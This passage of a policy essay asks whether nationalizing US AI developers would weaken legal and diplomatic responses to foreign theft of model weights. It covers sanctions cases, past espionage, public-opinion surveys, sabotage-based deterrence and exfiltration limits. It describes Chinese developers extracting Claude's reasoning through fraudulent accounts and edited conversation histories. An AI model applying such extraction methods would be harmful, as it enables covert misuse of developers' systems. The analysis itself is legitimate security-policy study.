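On October 19 the State Department sanctioned two companies that stood to gain from the theft, Ding's startup Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor that had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for shares. It also sanctioned three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus was sanctioned for financial or other support connected to the theft. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt.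 China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

Officials used PAIPA, which didn't require them to show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. They could therefore punish the Chinese companies two months after a judge had rejected the espionage charges. But they did have to show that the secrets belonged to a United States person, which was easy because Google owned them.

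### The hacking tools sold to a Russian broker

Peter Williams, an Australian, stole something much closer to a government secret. He was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its allies. He sold at least eight of Trenchant's tools to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys and resells ways of breaking into software. The price was up to $4 million in cryptocurrency.

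Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of ordinary trade secret theft. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million and other property, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His lawyers maintained that the tools weren't classified, according to ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026), which, if true, might explain why prosecutors relied on trade secret law. The judge still treated the crime as a security matter, saying that stealing from a company that sells such software to governments "necessarily implicates national security", iTnews' *Seven years' prison for Australian who sold zero-days to Russia* reported.

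On the day of the sentencing, the government sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, under two authorities. The State Department used PAIPA for the first time, against Zelenyuk and two of his companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The Treasury used the cyber sanctions order. Its announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale* (2026), called the stolen goods "U.S. Government Cyber Tools". But a Treasury statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* described them as proprietary tools made exclusively for the United States and select allies but stolen from an American company.

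Officials thus treated the tools as belonging to both the government and the company, and could use sanctions meant for the theft of business secrets because a company had made and sold them. A private developer that built a hacking model only for the NSA would be in much the same position as Trenchant. If the NSA built the model itself, there would be no sale and no company to name as the victim.

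Williams's sentence was more than seven times as long as Ding's, although both men were sentenced for stealing trade secrets from private companies. Williams had sold working hacking tools to a Russian broker and admitted that his employer lost $35 million. These facts probably explain more of the gap than anything in the statute.

Sentences in a few other cases also overlap, whichever law prosecutors used. A former contractor got 126 months for trying to give national defense information to a foreign government (Justice Department, *Former Defense Contractor Sentenced to Over 10 Years in Prison*). Mozaffar Khazaee got 97 months under export control law for trying to send military technology, including trade secrets, to Iran (Justice Department, *Former Connecticut Resident Sentenced to Over Eight Years in Prison*). An engineer got 60 months for selling his employer's satellite information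 to a supposed Russian agent (Justice Department, *Engineer at Defense Contractor who Sold Satellite Secrets*). Five cases can't settle much, but they suggest that what a person stole and who was meant to receive it matter at least as much to judges as who owned it.

### The same weights under four owners

Suppose hackers from a foreign intelligence service copy a model's weights over a network, with help from an employee, and pass them to a state-owned company in their own country. The private developer sells access to the model, and its weights are unclassified. The laboratory and the agency use the model only for government work, and their weights are classified.

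| Tool | Private company | Company with a minority state holding | Contractor-run government laboratory | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage charge | Yes | Yes | Probably | Arguable |
| Trade secret theft charge | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| Civil trade secret suit | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| Section 337 import ban | Only for physical goods | Only for physical goods | Unlikely | No |
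| Section 301 tariffs | Yes | Yes | Weaker case | Weaker case |
| PAIPA sanctions | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Cyber sanctions order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Espionage Act charge | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Theft of government property charge | No | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| Expulsion or covert response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The government would neither lose nor gain any penalties by taking a minority stake, because the company would still own the weights. That would be true of the 5 percent stake that OpenAI offered and the 50 percent stake that Sanders proposed.

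Nearly all the change in penalties comes with the move to a government laboratory run by a contractor. The government could then bring charges under the Espionage Act, but it becomes doubtful that the trade secret laws would apply, because the government owns the weights and nobody sells the model. Prosecutors could still argue that they apply, since the contractor is an American company and may hold a license. An agency has no contractor, so the charges and sanctions that were doubtful for the laboratory become unlikely.

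These losses come from closing the business, and a government could nationalize a developer without doing that. If it bought all of OpenAI's shares and left the corporation selling subscriptions, OpenAI would still be an American entity with trade secrets related to a commercial service. The government could also classify the models it kept for intelligence work. It could then prosecute spies under the Espionage Act for the classified models and under the commercial laws for the rest.

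Government ownership would be a worse trade for deterring a foreign intelligence service than a count of the penalties lost and gained suggests. The Espionage Act mostly threatens insiders, who live in the United States and can be imprisoned there, rather than hackers in Beijing. The penalties whose use would become doubtful, especially PAIPA sanctions and tariffs, put pressure on the companies that receive the stolen model and on their home country. Nationalization on the laboratory model would therefore deter potential accomplices more and those companies less.

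The cyber sanctions order would fill part of the gap, because it also covers companies that use trade secrets stolen by cyber means. But it wouldn't clearly apply if an insider carried the weights out on a drive, as a thief would probably have to do at a laboratory with no outside network connections. PAIPA fits that kind of theft better because it isn't limited to cyber means, but it protects only United States persons, so it may not protect a federal laboratory. Congress could fix this by adding the US government to the owners PAIPA protects, or the president could issue a new sanctions order for stolen AI, like the one Just Security proposes for distillation.

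## How governments have answered past thefts, and whether thieves were deterred

Governments rarely use every penalty their laws allow, so past cases are a better guide than the statutes to what a thief of model weights should expect. In the cases below, states that stole from American companies did not generally suffer clearly more than states that stole from American agencies and laboratories, as they would have if ownership mattered a great deal.

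| Victim | What the thieves took | Who got the blame | What followed | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1940s | Design of the plutonium bomb | Soviet agents | Prison terms and two executions | From 1950, about five years after the theft |
| Federal agencies and companies, 2020 (SolarWinds) | Emails and internal files | Russia's foreign intelligence service | Sanctions and ten expulsions | Four months after discovery |
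| State and Commerce Departments, 2023 | Officials' emails | Hackers based in China | No public penalty | Not applicable |
| Treasury Department, 2024 | Unclassified documents | A hacker tied to China's Ministry of State Security | Sanctions on the hacker | About six weeks after discovery |
| Boeing and other defense contractors, 2008–2014 | Files on the C-17, F-22 and F-35 aircraft | Su Bin and two hackers in China | 46 months in prison for Su | Arrest in 2014, up to six years after the thefts |
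| Steel, nuclear and solar companies, 2006–2014 | Designs, prices and strategy | Five Chinese military officers | Charges, but no trial | 2014, up to eight years after the thefts |
| Technology companies, 2006–2018 (APT10) | Trade secrets and personal data | Two hackers tied to the Ministry of State Security | Charges, allied protests and later EU sanctions | 2018, up to 12 years after the thefts |

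### Thefts from the state

The closest precedent for stealing from a federal AI laboratory is the Soviet theft of the atomic bomb's design. During the war the army owned Los Alamos and the University of California ran it, much as a contractor runs it today. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team there, gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was nearly a copy of it.

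Fuchs confessed in January 1950. A British court gave him 14 years, the most the law allowed for passing secrets to a country that had been an ally at the time, and he served nine. An American jury convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg of conspiring to commit espionage, and the government executed them in June 1953.

The Soviet state seems to have suffered no specific penalty. It denied any connection with Fuchs. American prosecutors charged a Soviet consular officer along with the Rosenbergs, but he had gone home in 1946. Relations were so bad by 1950 that an extra penalty would be hard to detect, and American export controls on the Soviet bloc were in place before Fuchs confessed. The people who handed over the secrets received the harshest punishments in the table, yet the Soviet government still got a bomb, probably a year or two sooner than it otherwise would have. This fits the earlier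 finding that the laws on state secrets mostly threaten insiders.

The SolarWinds case turned out very differently. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to network management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers then broke further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. As far as anyone has shown, they were gathering intelligence, which American officials had called fair game when China took the personnel files.

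In April 2021, President Biden expelled ten staff of the Russian embassy, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and barred American banks from buying new ruble bonds directly from the Russian government. NATO and the European Union issued statements of solidarity the same day. The United States therefore punished a foreign state publicly and fairly quickly for spying on its agencies, and its allies did not excuse the spying as something all states do.

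The package that punished Russia for SolarWinds also punished it for interfering in the 2020 election, so it isn't a clear example of a government punishing espionage. The White House justified the SolarWinds part by the scale of the breach and the cleanup costs it left to mostly private victims. An official who believed in the old distinction between spying on government agencies and harming companies could say that Biden was punishing only the recklessness toward companies. Neither the scale of the breach nor the cleanup costs would justify punishing a thief who quietly copied one model from one laboratory.

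The United States responded differently to two later Chinese operations. In 2023 hackers got into the email accounts of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador in Beijing. The United States announced no penalty, and Raimondo visited China the month after the breach became public. After hackers got into the Treasury in late 2024, the department sanctioned one of them within about six weeks, three days before Biden left office. Both operations targeted the same government under the same president, so ownership can't explain the difference.

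### Thefts from companies

Su Bin's case falls between military spying and commercial theft. Su, a Chinese businessman who worked in Canada, told two hackers in China which American defense companies and files to target, and translated what they took. The hackers claimed to have copied about 630,000 files on Boeing's C-17 military transport plane. Su pleaded guilty in March 2016 and admitted that he had hoped to profit by selling the data.

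Analysts classify such thefts differently. *Redline Drawn* (FireEye, 2016), an American security company's study of Chinese hacking, lists Su's case among the US government's measures against economic espionage. *From Blurred Lines to Red Lines* (Faesen, Sweijs and colleagues, 2020) treats the Chinese intrusion into Lockheed Martin for F-35 technology as conventional intelligence work with a military purpose, though Su's case also involved the F-35. Since analysts disagree even about the theft of fighter jet technology, they are unlikely to agree about the theft of a general-purpose AI model.

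Su went to prison because he was in Canada, where police could arrest him. His two partners stayed in China and never faced trial. A few weeks after Su's arrest, China detained a Canadian couple, which many people saw as retaliation.

In May 2014, the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. FireEye notes that these were the first American charges against foreign government personnel for commercial hacking. The officers had allegedly stolen pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was negotiating with a Chinese state company, and pricing information from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld. China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues.

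In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two members of APT10, a hacking group that broke into IT service providers and, through them, their clients. American officials said the hacking violated the 2015 understanding with China. Faesen and colleagues report that the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) condemned China, as did Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Germany and Poland. In July 2020 the EU sanctioned one of the two men, a third person and their company.

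That is the broadest allied protest in any of these cases, and it supports the view that the norm against commercial theft helps a victim gather allies. But Faesen and colleagues also say that European governments mostly made only non-binding protests, and that they coordinated less with Washington over China than over Russia. Support for the United States was about as wide after SolarWinds, whose victims included government agencies.

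The heaviest penalty for stealing company secrets was probably the 2018 tariffs, which the United States justified partly by Chinese hacking. They cost China far more than anything Russia suffered over SolarWinds. But they were also a response to forced technology transfer and Chinese industrial policy, and the president favored tariffs anyway. Faesen and colleagues argue that these mixed motives weakened the tariffs as a deterrent. Earlier measures had threatened particular thieves, while the tariffs fell on China as a whole. Relations also worsened whatever China did, so Chinese officials had little to gain by keeping their promise not to steal company secrets.

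### What the comparison can't settle

Seven cases from almost eighty years aren't enough to isolate the effect of ownership, because they also differ in the opponent and the size of the theft. Sanctions on China cost Americans much more than sanctions on Russia, since the United States trades much more with China. SolarWinds gave Russia a way into thousands of networks, while the 2023 breach exposed a limited number of mailboxes.

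Diplomatic timing also affects how governments respond. The Obama administration was preparing for Xi's visit when it decided how to respond to the theft of the personnel files, and the Biden administration was trying to repair relations with Beijing in the summer of 2023. Washington might respond more mildly to a theft from a federal AI laboratory in the week before a summit than to a theft from Anthropic in a year when relations are bad.

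Outsiders also see only the thefts that someone detected and disclosed, and only governments' public responses. The NSA may have answered some of these operations by breaking into Chinese or Russian networks. A government seems more likely to respond secretly when it wants to protect its sources, as it usually does after a theft of its own secrets. The public record could therefore understate the consequences thieves faced for stealing from agencies.

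### Surveys of the public

An experiment could avoid some of these problems by describing the same theft to different people and changing only the victim. No published experiment seems to have compared the theft of secrets from a government laboratory with theft from a company in this way, but some come close.

*Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism* (Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer, 2023) surveyed 3,036 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Each respondent read seven randomly assembled attack scenarios and said whether each was cyberterrorism. Respondents were 9.6 percentage points less likely to call an attack cyberterrorism when it targeted a shopping mall than when it targeted a military facility. They also applied the label more often to attacks on military facilities than to attacks on government offices or power stations.

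This surprised the researchers, since most definitions of terrorism require civilian victims. It also counts against the expectation that state ownership would make an attack more acceptable, because the public reserved the word "terrorism" for attacks on the most governmental target. However, Shandler and colleagues measured how people labeled the attacks, not whether they supported punishment. Their scenarios included stolen data only when the attackers also published it, and spies who want to use a model would not publish it.

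Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, asked Americans how the government should respond to hypothetical attacks. Respondents preferred to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, and wanted harsher measures as deaths and economic damage increased. They also favored harsher measures against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers. Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory*, which summarizes the experiment, reports that the type of target, whether a business, a hospital or the military, mattered less. Respondents chose about the same retaliation for billions of dollars in damage as for several deaths. A stolen frontier model could plausibly cause billions of dollars in damage, regardless of who owned it.

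In *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, Kreps and Das (2017) tested 2,000 people recruited online. Half read about a Russian cyberattack on banks, and half read about one that killed Americans by causing meltdowns at nuclear power plants. Support for airstrikes was about 32 percentage points higher in the second group, but support for sanctions and for a similar cyberattack in return didn't differ. Because the scenarios differed in both the target and the deaths, the study can't show which of the two raised support for airstrikes.

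They also found that telling people both parties accepted the intelligence agencies' conclusion about who was responsible raised support for sanctions, cyber retaliation and airstrikes by about 6 points each. This result may matter more for AI, because nationalization is a partisan issue in the United States. A theft from a nationalized laboratory might set off an argument about whose policy had failed, and some of that support could be lost. *Responding to uncertainty*, another survey experiment, argues that the certainty and timing of attribution affect support for retaliation more than the means or effects of an attack do.

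A poll on SolarWinds suggests that most Americans don't share the spies' tolerance for spying. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that 25 percent of men supported a physical attack on Russia, 34 percent a cyber response and 32 percent sanctions, while only 8 percent opposed any retaliation. Fewer women, 13 percent, supported physical force. The breach's best-known victims were federal agencies, so a president who lost a nationalized model to a foreign state couldn't count on the public to treat the theft as a normal part of espionage.

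### Did the 2015 understanding reduce theft?

Nationalization can remove only as much protection as the norm against commercial theft actually provides. To measure that protection, we need to know whether China stole less from companies after Obama and Xi made their promise in September 2015.

Chinese break-ins apparently did decline for a while. FireEye examined 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests, and 182 of them hit American organizations. The company counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the drop at 90 percent over two years and reported that security executives and government advisers thought China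 was keeping its word.

But most of the decline seems to have come too early for the promise to have caused it. FireEye dates its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. There was a further dip just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment, but the decline was already under way. FireEye concluded that the promise was only one point in a series of changes. Faesen and colleagues describe a consensus that the promise caused a significant decline, but the FireEye report they cite doesn't really support this.

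Several explanations compete with the promise.

American pressure is one possible explanation for the decline. The charges against the five officers came in May 2014, just before the decline began, and FireEye thinks Beijing probably took them more seriously than American skeptics did. The sanctions order of April 2015 and the threat to use it that summer came too late to start the decline, though they may have prolonged it. If the charges caused most of the decline, then penalties can restrain theft even when no defendant appears in court.

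Chinese politics is another possible explanation for the decline. After taking power in late 2012, Xi began a campaign against corruption, partly to stop officials and soldiers from using state resources for their own ends. Some military hackers may have been stealing for companies on the side, and Xi would have wanted to stop them even without American pressure. He took personal charge of cyber policy in February 2014. The large military reorganization of December 2015 came too late to have started the decline, but it probably disrupted hacking units in the months when the counts were lowest. Faesen and colleagues report that parts of the army's espionage work then moved to the Ministry of State Security.

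The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the intrusions its products and investigators detected, so better concealment would look the same as restraint. It found that one group replaced several of its tools after a public report exposed them in 2014. Another appears to have stopped attacking American organizations but kept breaking into American servers and using them as bases for operations elsewhere. But FireEye saw no coordinated change of methods across the groups. From mid-2014 to June 2016, one group kept hacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools and infrastructure.

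China may have found other ways to get the same secrets. The head of Germany's domestic intelligence service at the time linked the decline there to a surge in Chinese takeovers of technology firms, since a buyer gets the know-how legally. Recruitment was another route, and the promise covered only cyber theft. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes economic espionage as a significant part of the Thousand Talents Program, which China launched in 2008, seven years before the promise, to attract scientists. It cites a 2019 report that 600 of the program's recruits worked for American companies. The program wasn't a reaction to the promise, but it was available when hacking became riskier.

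The mix of victims gives a rough test of these explanations. The promise protected companies but not governments, so if Chinese hackers had followed it, intrusions into companies should have fallen while intrusions into government agencies stayed about level. FireEye reports an overall decline in intrusions against both private and public organizations, which fits a military shake-up or better concealment more easily than obedience to a rule about companies. This evidence is weak, because FireEye doesn't give separate counts and most of its examples are companies.

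FireEye also reports that intrusions continued, with 13 groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company. FireEye notes that navigation technology could serve military, security or economic ends, so nobody could say whether China had broken its promise without knowing how the group used the files.

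By most accounts, the hacking of companies increased again from 2017, in smaller but more sophisticated operations. American officials accused China of breaking the promise, and China denied the accusation. Burke suggests that Xi may have seen the promise as a personal commitment to Obama that lapsed when Trump took office. He also mentions the argument that China never meant to keep the promise for long, and accepted it because doing so helped Xi clean up the army and adopt quieter methods. Faesen and colleagues put more weight on the collapse of relations under Trump, which removed China's reasons to comply.

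The promise probably prevented some theft for a year or two, mainly because sanctions and a summit backed it. There is little sign that Chinese officials came to think stealing from companies was wrong.

### Chinese distillation of American models

For AI, the nearest thing to a current test of deterrence is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. According to Just Security, one network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones. When Anthropic closed accounts, new ones appeared within hours. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns.

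Distillation is an imperfect test of the 2015 promise. The distillers are companies, and the promise applies only if the Chinese government knowingly supported them. They also paid or tricked their way into a commercial service rather than breaking into a laboratory, and it is unsettled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. But the victims were private, the beneficiaries were commercial rivals and the scale was enormous. If the United States reserves its anger for the theft of company secrets, it should have reacted strongly to distillation.

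For months the US government mostly made accusations. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* that the White House had held back from blacklisting the company to avoid raising tensions before Trump's meeting with Xi. The proposed grounds were DeepSeek's help to the Chinese military and intelligence services. American officials usually treat such help as more serious than copying.

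Moonshot's release of its model Kimi K3 in July made the issue much more urgent. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says the release squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. American officials talked of sanctions, and Beijing told them to stop politicizing technology and trade, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). On September 8 the NSA issued an advisory, and American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic separately accused seven Chinese laboratories.

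By mid-October the government had still not put any company on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). It did sanction the companies tied to the Google engineer Linwei Ding that month, so officials were willing to punish a conventional theft of files. The Commerce Department had already added the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to the list in January 2025 for helping to modernize the Chinese military, and the company went on releasing competitive models.

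The accusations didn't stop China's use of distillation, which was still broadening in mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report. In the spring, Just Security had described the distillers' position as "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost". Nine months after the first disclosures, that was still roughly true of legal penalties.

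Restricting distillation and access to computing seems to have hurt the Chinese developers. Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which distillers had used to draw out the model's reasoning, and separated its older models from its newer ones. The US government restricted Chinese access to data centers abroad. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported on November 26 that these measures together were delaying major releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually took six months between major models but expected to take 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

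These reports don't show how much of the effect came from the chip rules and how much from the companies' own blocks. Moonshot's figure is also a forecast for a complete cutoff, which hadn't happened. But the order of events is suggestive. Public blame had little visible effect between February and mid-November, while measures that made copying or training harder had affected release dates by the end of November.

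Nationalization could end distillation of a model if the new owner stopped selling access to it, because foreign companies would have no outputs to copy. But without that alternative, they would have more reason to steal the weights. The crackdown of November 2026 may already be giving them more reason to steal weights from private developers.

### How much there is to lose

Giving up the norm against commercial theft would be a small loss if it restrained little. China partly held back for perhaps two years because of it, though some of that restraint probably had other causes. The United States was slow to punish distillation despite the norm, yet it punished both Russia after SolarWinds and the Treasury hacker, whose thefts the norm didn't cover. A foreign intelligence service that looked at these cases would have little reason to wait for nationalization before stealing a model, or to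 feel safe from punishment if it stole one afterwards.

The norm should not be dismissed completely, for two reasons. First, even a short period of restraint can be valuable in AI. A frontier model loses most of its lead within months, so a promise that China kept for two years would protect several generations of models. Second, a president who wanted to repeat the 2015 bargain would find it easier if companies still owned the models, because both sides could reuse the existing wording. Obama never got China to promise not to spy on federal laboratories, and no successor seems likely to.

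The other is the harm done by successful commercial theft. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms, 80 percent of which benefited China. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending had fallen by about 40 percent. Firms that foiled the thief had no such decline, which makes it more likely that the theft caused the damage. If losing the norm led to even a few more successful thefts, the harm could be large.

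Kao and Tadepalli also found that the lost revenue was concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology stays valuable for a long time. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, spend enormous sums to replace their own models, so an AI company might recover from a theft faster than a paint manufacturer would. The norm against commercial theft was never meant to prevent the separate damage that a foreign intelligence service could do with the stolen model.

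## Whether some spying on state AI projects should be accepted

A spy can steal an AI project's weights, or can simply observe, finding out what the project can do, how fast it is progressing and what the rival government plans to do with it. In the arguments so far, spying on a laboratory has mostly meant stealing its weights, so it has seemed that it would be a loss if nationalization led other states to accept spying on American AI. But a government could reasonably tolerate observation and still try hard to stop spies from copying the weights.

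### How observing can help states cooperate

Christopher Baker, then a law student, argued in *Tolerance of International Espionage* (2003) that states benefit from tolerating spies because spying helps them cooperate. A state that signs an arms agreement risks the other side cheating. Inspections reduce that risk, but they are often scheduled, which gives a cheater time to prepare. Satellites can't see what a leader intends, and India was able to hide its preparations for a nuclear test from them because it knew when they would pass over the site. Spies supply some of the missing information, so governments sign agreements they would otherwise consider too risky. Baker added that leaders who can't get strict inspections past opponents at home may settle for weaker ones if their spies can check the rest.

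Baker cites North Korea as an example of what happens without good spying. In October 2002, it revealed a secret nuclear weapons program, eight years after agreeing to freeze its nuclear work. Baker thinks effective espionage might have exposed the program years earlier, when diplomacy had a better chance. But the example counts somewhat against him, since North Korea cheated even though other states were free to spy on it.

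The law already permits some of this, but how much depends on what counts as spying. According to Michigan Law, the law professor Steven Ratner notes that international law explicitly allows some spying to check that states are obeying treaties. Baker uses "espionage" only for deceitful collection by people, not for the satellites and other technical means that arms treaties authorize. His definition doesn't clearly cover hacking, but his reasoning still applies to it, because a hacker who reads a laboratory's test results can also catch a government breaking a promise.

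The United States and China have made few promises about AI that a spy could check, so for now observing would mainly be useful for calming false fears. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is close to a model that would give it military dominance, and they would sabotage the project if they put the chance above 20 percent. Without more information, they sabotage it. Now suppose they have a source in the laboratory who would report warning signs in 90 percent of cases where the danger was real and in 10 percent where it wasn't. If the source reports nothing alarming, the chance falls to about 5 percent and the officials hold back. They would get such a report about two-thirds of the time.

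A less accurate source might report warning signs in 60 percent of real cases and 40 percent of false ones. Then a report of no warning signs lowers the chance only to 22 percent, and the officials attack anyway. So tolerating spies prevents a mistaken attack only if their reports are fairly accurate.

Spying can also create fear. According to an essay in Engelsberg Ideas, fear of British espionage caused a panic in the Soviet Union between the world wars, which ended in a brief war scare in 1927. Baker says little about this risk. It would probably be higher for a secret federal laboratory, because an intrusion there looks more like a military threat.

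### Deterring dangerous projects by threatening sabotage

A more ambitious case for observing comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is supposed to work like this:

1. A state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. Its rivals expect to be dominated if it succeeds, and endangered if it loses control of what it builds.
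2. The rivals' spies watch the project and report how close it is.
3. The rivals threaten to sabotage the project. If threats fail, they can tamper with it secretly, then attack it openly over networks and finally bomb the data centers.
4. The state expects all this, so it slows down or negotiates limits that others can verify.

The threat is to wreck the project rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the threat can therefore work even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. But rivals need to be able to see into the project. Otherwise they don't know when to threaten it, and they may bomb a data center that only runs chatbots.

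Some vulnerability to spies can be useful to the country being spied on. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. That conflicts with the security case for nationalization, which depends on sealed rooms, vetted staff and computers with no outside connection. The American government would consider such a laboratory protection, but Beijing might conclude that it had to strike before the laboratory was secured.

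Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a dilemma in which security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. They leave open whether any laboratory could strike this balance. Moderate security might achieve it, because a state's hackers can get through defenses that stop a criminal gang, but those hackers could then also copy the model weights.

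Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could observe each other's AI projects well enough for MAIM to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that the things spies can count most easily, such as chips and data centers, are poor guides to progress. The Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Progress may also come in bursts that end before anyone can respond. AI development is also spread across at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone, some with several sites.

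Arnold worries that the United States could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new algorithm and do nothing until China had won. He also thinks the spying MAIM requires could itself raise tensions, since agents sent to monitor a rival's progress could easily steal the secrets behind it.

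Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their proposal. They also say most projections allow months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that spies would see enough. MIRI, a research institute that favors an international halt to frontier AI, also argues in *Refining MAIM* that the proposed red lines are unclear and hard to monitor.

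If the US government merged the country's AI developers into one project, foreign spies would have fewer places to watch, but less information would be public. Private developers sell their models, so a Chinese analyst can test much of what OpenAI has built for the price of a subscription. Developers also advertise, publish research and report to shareholders. A secret federal laboratory would do none of this, so rivals would need spies to learn what they can now learn openly. Nationalization would therefore strengthen the case for tolerating foreign observers, but it would also make their work harder.

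### Why copying is harder to tolerate

Neither Baker's argument nor the sabotage proposal requires anyone to copy the model's weights. A spy can check whether a state is keeping a promise, or warn of a dangerous project, without doing so.

Copying also adds new dangers. Barnett and Scher warn that if advanced AI spread to reckless or malicious groups, it could lead to artificial pandemics or major cyberattacks. A foreign intelligence service isn't such a group, but its copy would sit on another network with its own weaknesses and disloyal employees, where the original developer couldn't protect it.

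A theft also shortens the leader's lead, which may leave less time for caution. Suppose an American project is nine months ahead of China, and its managers want to test a new model for dangerous behavior for three months, which would still leave them six months ahead. If China copies the model before the tests begin, Chinese officials can use it at once, and the managers will come under pressure to skip the tests. The Americans would still know how to build the next model, so they wouldn't lose the whole lead. But both sides would probably move faster and trust each other less.

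There is an argument for leaving rivals some chance to steal. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They don't recommend tolerating theft, but if they are right, a laboratory that nobody could steal from might be more dangerous than one with ordinary weaknesses.

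Copying would probably not reassure such a country for long. Russia would have to steal again each time the copied model went out of date, and one failed attempt would bring the fear back. Reliable information about what the Americans were doing, and some influence over the limits, might do more to make war look unnecessary.

### Whether anyone could tell the difference

What a spy takes from a laboratory usually falls somewhere between pure observation and a working copy.

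| What the spy takes | What it reveals about the rival | What it adds to the spy's own AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders and power use | The rough size of the project | Almost nothing |
| Plans for using the models | Intentions | Almost nothing |
| Internal test results | What the models can do | A little, such as which approaches work |
| Training code and research notes | How fast the next model may arrive | Methods that stay useful for years |
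| Weights | Exactly what the model can do | A working model |

Training methods are the hardest to classify. A government can learn from a rival's research note on a new algorithm that the rival is about to leap ahead, and its engineers can use the same note to make the same advance. The bomb design that Soviet agents took from Los Alamos was useful in both ways.

Even copying a model's weights can be a form of observation, because the surest way to find out what a model can do is to run it. Secrecy could backfire here too. A foreign service that can buy access to a commercial model has little need to steal it just for testing. If the model is available only inside a federal laboratory, the service could honestly say that it took the weights to find out how dangerous the model was.

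Model weights are somewhat easier to protect from hackers than test results or plans because they take up far more space. Test results and plans might take up a few megabytes, while the weights of a leading model might fill a terabyte. If a laboratory let no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave its network, a hacker would need 100 days to copy the weights, but the limit would barely slow down one who wanted the test results. Nor would it stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive.

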